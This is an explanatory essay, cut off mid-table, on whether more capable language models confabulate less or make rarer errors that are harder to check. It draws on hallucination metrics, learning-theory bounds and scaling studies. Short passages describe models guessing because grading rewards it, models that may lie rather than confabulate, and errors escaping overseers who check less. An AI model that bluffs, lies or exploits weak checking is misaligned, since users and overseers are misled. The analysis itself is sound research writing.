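# Will more capable AI models confabulate less, or make rarer errors that are harder to check?

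## What confabulation is and what would count as shrinking or shifting

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting, a piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing and then adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its answers on familiar subjects are mostly right, but occasionally it presents a plausible false statement as fact, as fluently as it states everything else. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but some prefer confabulation, a word neurologists use for false memories that a patient reports without any wish to deceive.

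Models have become far more capable through more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), more data, better training, longer reasoning or tools such as web search. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models, though the problem persists in the best current ones. Errors may simply keep getting rarer. Or the remaining errors may be concentrated in obscure facts and in claims that the person relying on the model can hardly check, in which case a falling error count would make the models look more reliable than they are.

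### Three titles for one dissertation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three popular chatbots answered in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the models searched the web, so they relied on what training had stored in their parameters.

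Each answer looks the way a right answer would look. A machine-learning researcher could well have written a dissertation under any of the three titles, and nothing in the wording marks off the invented part. A blameless response was also open to every model: "I don't know". Even an explicit invitation to use it may not help. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. (Their explanation, in short, is that training and grading reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.)

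Some researchers use "confabulation" only for answers that change when the question is repeated. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it this way. The wider sense, which includes false answers that stay the same, suits the present question better because those answers are also errors, and their consistency gives a checker less evidence of the error.

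### What the term leaves out

Lying is different from confabulation. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, follows a standard philosophical definition in which a liar states something they believe to be false and intends the hearer to accept it as true. The test therefore compares what a model states with what it appears to believe, and then compares that belief with the facts. A chatbot that has the right title stored but gives a wrong one because some goal favours it fails the first comparison. A chatbot that has no title stored and makes one up fails only the second, if it can be said to have a belief at all. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that people often confuse lying with confabulation. The distinction matters here because a more capable model could confabulate less and lie more, and a count of false statements would not separate the two trends.

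Outdated knowledge is a second kind of error that resembles confabulation. A model whose training text stops in early 2024 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, which was true when its sources were written and is false now. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and defines hallucination more strictly than most, as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. A popular misconception learned from the training text therefore does not count either. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and most tests simply compare answers with the facts. Old information need not distort such a test much. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

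Other answers contradict a text the user has supplied, as when a model summarises a contract and gets a clause wrong. Researchers call these errors intrinsic, and call errors about the outside world extrinsic. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question. Bang and colleagues consider intrinsic errors generally easy to verify, since the source is at hand, and extrinsic ones hard, since the truth could be anywhere in the training data. Their view of intrinsic errors seems right for a letter count but doubtful for a summary of a 300-page case file. The invented dissertation titles are extrinsic errors, which are the main subject here, though intrinsic errors become more important when models work from search results.

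### Counting errors

To count confabulations, a tester needs questions with known answers and a rule for sorting the responses. Jackson and colleagues use a second model to sort them into four classes. One example question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as no attempt. Declining to answer in this way, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

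Two measures follow.

- Wrong-answer share = wrong answers ÷ all questions asked.
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right.

The first measures how often a question gets a false answer. The second measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A headline about a "hallucination rate" could refer to either of these or to a third measure. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) calls the wrong-answer share the "rate of hallucination", while Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions the model attempted.

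They can move in opposite directions. Take two invented models and put the same 100 questions to both.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 36 | 24 |
| "I don't know" | 24 | 6 |
| Wrong-answer share | 36% | 24% |
| Wrong answers ÷ attempts | 47% | 26% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% (36 of 60) | 80% (24 of 30) |

The newer model has more knowledge and gives a third fewer wrong answers. Its hallucination rate has nevertheless gone up, because it guesses at 24 of the 30 questions it cannot answer, where the older one guessed at 36 of 60. Neither figure is misleading once the arithmetic that ties them together is in view:

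wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

For the older model that is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, and for the newer one 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The newer model is therefore better for someone who asks a broad range of questions, but worse for someone who asks only about things that neither model knows. Real models show the same pattern. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

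Low hallucination rates need the same care. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 8%, but this reflects how seldom it guesses and doesn't measure how much it knows. A model that declined every question would score zero on both measures. Jackson and colleagues also compute a net score, right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions, and they acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. Any claim that confabulation is falling therefore has to include the abstention rate.

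### Two hypotheses, and how each could fail

The first hypothesis is that confabulation shrinks, meaning that more capable models make fewer false claims. Testing this requires comparing successive models on the same questions. The hypothesis fails if later models give as many wrong answers as earlier ones, or if they give fewer only because they refuse more questions, including ones that earlier models answered correctly.

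The second claim is that confabulation shifts. Compared with a weaker model's errors, a larger share of a stronger model's errors concerns rarely mentioned subjects, or the errors take more effort to check, or both. The claim is false if a stronger model's errors are split between common and rare subjects in the same proportions as a weaker model's and take no more effort to catch.

Shrinking and shifting are independent, and both can happen at once. Suppose a weak model makes 100 errors, 30 of them about obscure matters, and a stronger one makes 20, 15 of them about obscure matters. Errors have shrunk by 80%, and they have also shifted, because the share about obscure matters has risen from 30% to 75%. Yet the number of errors about obscure matters has halved, so a shift alone doesn't show that anything has got worse.

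Rarity and difficulty of checking also need separate treatment, although people often conflate them. A subject's rarity depends on how often it comes up in the training text, which outsiders can estimate. Bang and colleagues, for instance, sort Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the web of links, as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training text. The difficulty of checking a claim is the time, skill and access an overseer needs to find out whether it is true. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to accept the claim, which could be a user, an expert reviewer, a developer or another model.

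Claims about rare subjects can be easy to check. An obscure person's birthday may take a minute to look up, and a library catalogue would settle a question about Kalai's dissertation. A summary of a famous novel can be harder to check even though the book is easy to find, because a reader who wants to know whether the summary misstates a motive in chapter thirty has to read that chapter. Errors in software can also be hard to spot. In a December 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic quotes a security engineer who described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way"; only someone with experience would have seen the problem. The proposal was a flawed design rather than a false fact, but a false claim about why a design is safe would be just as hard for a novice to catch.

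### From errors made to errors missed

What finally matters to the people relying on a model is the undetected error, a false claim that its overseer accepts. Its frequency depends on three quantities:

undetected errors = claims made × share wrong × share of wrong claims missed

When claims differ in kind, the product must be calculated for each kind and the results added. This sum is true by definition, but it shows how much of a shrinkage a shift could cancel.

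Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 10% of them wrong, and the overseer misses 20% of the errors. That leaves 20 of the 100 errors undetected. A better model makes 1,000 claims with only 2% wrong, but its errors are harder to spot and the overseer misses 75% of them. That leaves 15 of the 20 undetected, so total errors fall by 80% but undetected errors fall by only 25%. Even if the overseer missed all 20, there would be no more undetected errors than before. For undetected errors to increase, the share missed has to grow by a larger factor than the share wrong falls. That growth is limited because the share missed cannot exceed 100%, but there is more room for it where checking used to work well. An overseer who once missed 5% of errors could become twenty times worse.

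In the same example, the overseer catches 80 errors per 1,000 claims with the first model and only 5 with the second. Caught errors fall by a factor of sixteen, while missed errors fall by only a quarter. A person judging by the errors they see would conclude that the model had become very nearly trustworthy, and might well check it less. Less checking would further raise the share of errors missed even if the errors themselves had not changed, so a rise in that share is not enough to prove a shift.

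The identity also treats all errors as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. When harms differ that much, each kind of claim needs a weight that reflects the harm an error would do.

The mix of claims also changes, because people bring harder work to better models. Suppose an older model gets 4% of easy claims and 20% of hard ones wrong, and a newer model halves both rates. If users asked the old model for 900 easy claims and 100 hard ones, they received 56 errors. If users ask the new one for 500 of each, they receive 60. If overseers miss 10% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones in both cases, undetected errors roughly double, from about 16 to 31, even though the model has improved on both kinds of claim and the overseers have become no worse at catching errors.

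Some evidence suggests that the mix does move this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026, and finds that the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. In the staff study, the average complexity of tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale over six months of 2025, while the number of human turns per session fell by a third. These figures describe work, mostly programming, and are only a rough guide to the difficulty of factual claims. The shift is also not uniform, since Anthropic (2026) reports that growing sign-ups from around February brought more casual users to its chatbot.

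Benchmarks avoid the problem only while their questions stay the same, and the questions often change. For version 1.1 of its test, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and it warns that this alone lowers most models' scores. Jackson and colleagues had already tested their original questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough. Such filtering keeps a test useful for ranking models, but it also fills the test with the kind of fact that current models miss, so errors on it would look obscure whether or not errors in general had shifted.

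## What learning theory predicts

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, sets a minimum on how often a certain kind of model will get patternless facts wrong. A private person's birthday is one such fact, because it may appear in a single obituary and can't be inferred from anything else in a language model's training text. The same text mentions the capital of France thousands of times, and the rules of addition determine a sum even if no document contains it.

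### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text must state falsehoods about patternless facts at a rate close to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in that text. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of the reviews. This fact is patternless because other people's lunch posts don't help anyone judge whether it is true.

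The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet caught. The estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by 1,000. A species that makes up a share p of the population adds, on average, p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the estimate after N catches. The chance that the species is missing from those N catches and then turns up next is p(1 − p)^N. The estimate works because these two numbers are almost the same, and they remain close when summed over all species.

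With facts in place of butterflies, the once-only share is the singleton rate:

singleton rate = facts mentioned exactly once ÷ all mentions of facts

The divisor counts mentions, so Einstein's birthday adds a great deal to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top.

The argument also depends on calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthdays it gives only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model must assign about 20% probability to birthdays it has not seen. It has no information about those dates, so nearly all of that probability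 falls on wrong ones, and about 20% of the birthdays it states will be false.

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions: independent training documents with at most one fact each, no false statements among them, and unseen claims that are on average equally likely to be true. They chose these conditions because any errors that arise under them can't be caused by bad data. They also remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should be expected to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy, so greater capability alone would not eliminate hallucination at this stage of training.

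### The Is-It-Valid test

Kalai and colleagues later derived the singleton result from a broader one that also covers questions, abstentions and errors on facts that do follow a pattern. They reason that a model able to write only valid statements could also be used to recognise them, so where valid statements are hard to recognise, a model must also make errors when writing.

They turn recognition into a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items come from the training text, which contains only valid statements by assumption, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. A language model can take this test without any change, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a threshold, the item counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The result is

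err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model, used as a classifier, gets wrong
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors; the threshold is 1/|E|
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

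The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail. One way is to accept an error, which happens only when the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The test presents any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as the test presents it.

The classifier may also reject valid texts. The training distribution gives the rejected texts a total probability equal to twice what they add to err_iiv. The model has to put the same total below the threshold, give or take δ. Each valid text there can receive at most 1/|E|, so together they can receive at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability goes to errors.

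Birthdays can again be used to check the bound. When the model answers questions, the fraction |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is about 0.005. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to 80% of the questions, has no information on the other 20%, and spreads its guesses evenly over the year. Each guess has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies half of their test items, and err_iiv is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. With δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 = 0.195. The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or just under 0.20, so in this case the bound is only about 0.005 below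 the actual rate.

For patternless facts in general, Kalai and colleagues replace 2 × err_iiv in the minimum error rate with the singleton rate, minus a correction for sample size. By their formula, the correction is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. Training cannot depend on answers that are absent from the data, so their proof treats those answers as if they were picked at random after training, when no algorithm could guess them better than chance. They also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, which shows that a model can reach the minimum.

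### Where the bound applies

This all applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little probability, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's histograms showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterward.

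Later training can therefore lower the bound on errors by making the model less calibrated. In the birthday example, if the model answers "I don't know" to every question about the 20% it has no information on, its errors drop to zero. But it now puts 20% of its probability on a reply that never appears in the example's training text, so δ rises to 0.20 and the bound falls slightly below zero, where any error rate satisfies it.

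The singleton rate also leaves out many errors that base models make. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear several times in the training data. A paper usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

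Errors caused by a model's weakness should become less common as models improve. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it, cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time when the two cases are equally common. A model that uses the whole sentence can distinguish them. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues found that R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

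If errors of this sort disappear while errors from missing information remain, the latter will make up a growing share of the total. This is the best theoretical argument that errors will shift towards rare facts, but it is an inference from how the theory classifies errors, and no theorem here proves it. Other kinds of error could also survive, including falsehoods copied from the training text and wrong answers to problems that are too hard for any computer, such as breaking a cipher.

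None of the quantities in these bounds measures how hard an error is to check. The singleton rate depends on how often facts are mentioned, and |E| is the number of wrong alternatives. But the theory does apply to one kind of overseer, a second model trained on the same text. This model has no more information about the missing date than the first. It might notice that the first model is guessing, for instance by asking twice and getting two dates, but it could not supply the correct date from memory.

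### What more data does

More capable models are usually trained on more text, so it matters how fast the singleton rate falls as the text grows. That depends on how mentions are distributed among facts, which the theorems don't specify. A common assumption for language is a power law, in which the r-th most mentioned fact has a frequency proportional to 1/r^a for some exponent a above 1.

Under that assumption, N mentions cover most facts down to the rank at which the expected number of mentions is about one, which is roughly rank N^(1/a). The singletons lie mostly around that edge, so their number also grows as N^(1/a). Dividing by N gives

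singleton rate ∝ N^(1/a − 1)

The following hypothetical figures illustrate how much of the original singleton rate remains after the training text grows.

| Growth in training text | a = 1.1 | a = 1.23 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 81% | 65% | 32% |
| 100 times | 66% | 42% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 53% | 27% | 3% |

With an exponent of 1.23, a singleton rate of 20% would fall to 13% after a tenfold increase in text, and halving the rate would take about 40 times as much text. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. The singleton rate can still fall, because it is a share of mentions rather than of distinct entities.

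In this illustration, a model trained on more text makes fewer errors, and those errors involve rarer facts. With ten times the text, the model sees facts about a tenth as common, and its errors shift to rarer facts accordingly. This result follows from assuming that the model remembers everything it has read and errs only on what it has not, so the calculation is not evidence that real errors shift in the same way.

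It also assumes that extra text is made up of new samples from the same source, and that people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this match between training examples and users' questions is unrealistic, and expect higher error rates where it fails.

### A test on small models

The prediction about singletons is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders can't inspect their training text. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own training sets so that they could control the singleton rate.

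In their simplest experiments, Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on film records from the database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more often than others, trained each model on 10,000 samples, and had it generate 10,000 new records. They counted a generated record as false if it was not in the list of true ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

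Errors rose with the singleton rate, as predicted, but only about half as fast as the slogan "20% singletons, 20% errors" would suggest. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate in these models. So a count of singletons does not directly give the error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied a good deal with model type, capacity and data, so they tested only the general relationship. Models that looked further back than one item memorised better and made fewer errors.

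They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2) on 10,000 synthetic biographies, varying the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again made fewer false statements, and they learned faster.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately increased miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training cut false statements by roughly 40%, with little change in the model's accuracy when prompted for particular facts. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had seen, so it produced statements it had not seen less often. In GPT-2, repetition at the start of training cut false statements by 8–10%, but repetition at the end increased them. The experiment supports the theoretical claim that a model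 can trade calibration for fewer errors, but it doesn't settle when developers should repeat examples.

These models are small by current standards, and the facts are simple records and biographies. The work was also not wholly independent of the two theorists. Miao and Kearns thank both of them, and the journal's two reviewers have the same initials and affiliations as the theorists. Still, the experiments vary the singleton rate directly, which no comparison of finished commercial models can do.

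### Is confabulation inevitable?

Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained on repeated facts may keep returning to them. A model can always avoid errors by saying less, and much of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is about whether this counts as a solution.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make the most sweeping claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class, in every state of training, and all possible questions. They then define the "truth" so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, because it is wrong on every question from its own place in the list onwards.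 *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that no increase in size or training can remove all hallucinations.

The mathematics is sound, but the proof uses an artificial ground truth constructed to disagree with the models. It gives no reason to think that models must fail in the same way on questions about birthdays or case law. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless the constructed truth happens to contain it. Their definition of hallucination is therefore much broader than a plausible falsehood.

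Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. Even if a model fails on infinitely many questions, people may almost never ask them. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, a user will meet a failure less than once in a million questions. They prove that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can get arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is.

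Their proof uses a program they call a rote memorizer, which stores question–answer pairs and returns an empty string for any question it has not stored. This is not a practical way to build a better chatbot. By their formula, covering questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-letter alphabet would take more than 10^30 correct training examples. They acknowledge that the amount can be huge and show that it cannot be much smaller without assumptions about the structure of language. The result is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's, because the singleton rate is close to zero once a program has seen nearly everything that anyone will ask.

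Other researchers have studied what a model must give up to avoid errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) analyzed an algorithm that receives more and more valid sentences of an unknown language, which stands for the set of all true statements. The algorithm is also given a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, that includes the correct one. They showed that it can always reach a point after which it produces only new, valid sentences, but their algorithm does this by narrowing the range of sentences it produces.

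*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. For most interesting lists of languages, no algorithm in a broad class that includes today's language models can avoid invalid sentences and also cover all the valid ones. This is because valid examples alone may never distinguish the true language from a slightly larger one that contains it. An algorithm that tries to cover everything therefore risks including the extra, invalid sentences, and it can avoid that risk only by leaving out valid ones.

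Later results make the trade-off look less severe. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, constructed an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers a positive share of the language. With earlier methods, that share could shrink toward zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of error rate and coverage, some collections of languages allow that combination but no stricter one. Exactly when a higher error rate allows wider coverage is still an open question.

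Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the impossibility no longer holds if the algorithm sees examples labelled as invalid as well as valid ones. It can then achieve full coverage without errors for any countable list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that corrective feedback after pretraining could be crucial. All of these results describe the long run, with unlimited examples, and do not quantify the errors of any particular model.

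Kalai and colleagues reject inevitability more bluntly, under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A program with a table of questions and answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use, so the example shows only that avoiding hallucinations is possible. OpenAI's post on the research still calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

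## Comparisons of small and large models on rare facts

The singleton bound is only a minimum. Real models also make errors on facts that appear many times in their training text, and small models do so more often than large ones. To find out which errors disappear as models grow, researchers ask models of different sizes the same questions and sort the answers by how common each fact is.

### Early results

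Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two trivia datasets. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

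Two checks suggest that rare questions are not simply harder for everyone. People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many such documents, so the documents were probably a cause of the right answers.

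Larger models also did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to do well on such questions. They give one quadrillion parameters in their introduction and more than one quintillion, a thousand times as many, in a later section. The trend fits well over the tested range, but it evidently doesn't give a dependable estimate far outside it.

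Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found even less benefit in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote 14,000 questions and measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and a version of GPT-3 19%. Most of the gain from size came on popular subjects. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a right answer was roughly 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.4 for GPT-3. The larger model's errors were therefore more concentrated on rare subjects, although a weak model that also fails on popular subjects can hardly show a strong correlation.

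Larger models may do better on rare facts because they can store more information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the data contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter. A birth date in their data takes about 16 bits, so storing one uses the capacity of about eight parameters. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

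Storage capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why much larger models still get rare facts wrong, because repetition also matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, capacity fell to one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of two. Better-organised training text might therefore help with rare facts even if models stay the same size. The experiments covered only facts that appeared far more than once or twice in training.

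### A formula for size and rarity

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues combined model size and topic rarity in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each one with OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other records.

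A reference earns points for each detail that matches a real work and loses points for each detail that contradicts it. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) count the most, followed by the authors, then the year and the journal or publisher. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.60. Another model, Kimi K2, graded each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. Quality is the product of the two scores.

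Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where

- P is the number of parameters, in billions
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a stand-in for how much the training text says about it
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

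The formula comes from treating recall as picking out a signal from noise. A network stores more concepts than it has independent directions to represent them in, so the representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the network retrieves one concept, the overlapping ones interfere, and this interference is the noise. Two random directions in N-dimensional space typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger network has less noise. A concept that appears more often in training has a stronger signal, and recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the noise.

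If signal and noise both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this argument motivates the S-shaped curve but doesn't derive it, and that they can't test the separate power laws with their data.

The coefficients imply that a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works. Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 inside the brackets, while ten times as many works on a topic add 0.46.

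The formula gives these scores for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and for the rarest topic. The last column shows the rarest topic's share of the total shortfall from a perfect score, assuming equal numbers of references on both topics.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rarest topic | Rarest topic's share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 56% |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 67% |
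| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 78% |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 83% |

Under this formula, the shortfall decreases on both topics but faster on the common one, so confabulation declines overall and becomes more concentrated on the rarest topic. As both scores approach 1, the rarest topic's share of the shortfall levels off at about 89%, while the shortfall itself keeps shrinking.

### Three regimes

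At the bottom of the S-shaped curve, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1 billion parameters, produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. An overseer could spot errors like these without looking anything up.

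In the middle of the range, quality rises steadily with model size and coverage of the topic. The gains get smaller near the ceiling. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85.

Size and topic frequency together account for about 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the remainder comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters but scored 0.32 and 0.05.

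### Evidence of movement down the tail

If larger models recall more of the long tail, the very large number of facts that each get few mentions, the real papers they recall should be less famous. Smith and colleagues tested this by looking up the citation count of each reference the models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size cut the median by a little more than half.

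This is direct evidence that larger models recall lesser-known papers. It is less informative about their errors, because an invented paper has no citation count. The models also chose which papers to list, so a larger model may have cited fewer famous works partly because it kept closer to the topic.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores are better evidence about errors. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarest topic, so the rarest topic accounts for 85% of the two topics' combined shortfall. But the rarest topic's score is based on one answer of at most ten references. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between topic frequency and DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores was only 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models. Smith and colleagues attribute this low correlation to a ceiling effect, in which scores are too close together to show a trend. Even so, rarity was a poor guide to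 which topics had the most errors in the best model they tested. The shift of errors toward rare topics is clearer in the models that scored below it.

### How large a model would the rarest topic need?

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic. The published coefficients give a lower figure. For a score of 0.90, the expression in brackets must equal ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.197. With S = 32,

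log₁₀ P = (2.197 + 5.19 − 0.46 × 1.505) / 1.48 = 4.52

so P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding in the coefficients can't explain the difference, since the least favourable rounding gives only 35 trillion.

But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the fit. Smith and colleagues report a standard error of 0.09 for the coefficient 1.48. Changing that coefficient by one standard error in either direction, with the others fixed, gives estimates from 18 trillion to 66 trillion. The researchers also warn that the standard errors are too small, because they were calculated as if scores from the same model were independent.

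Other reasonable starting points widen the range further.

| Basis of the estimate | Parameters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|
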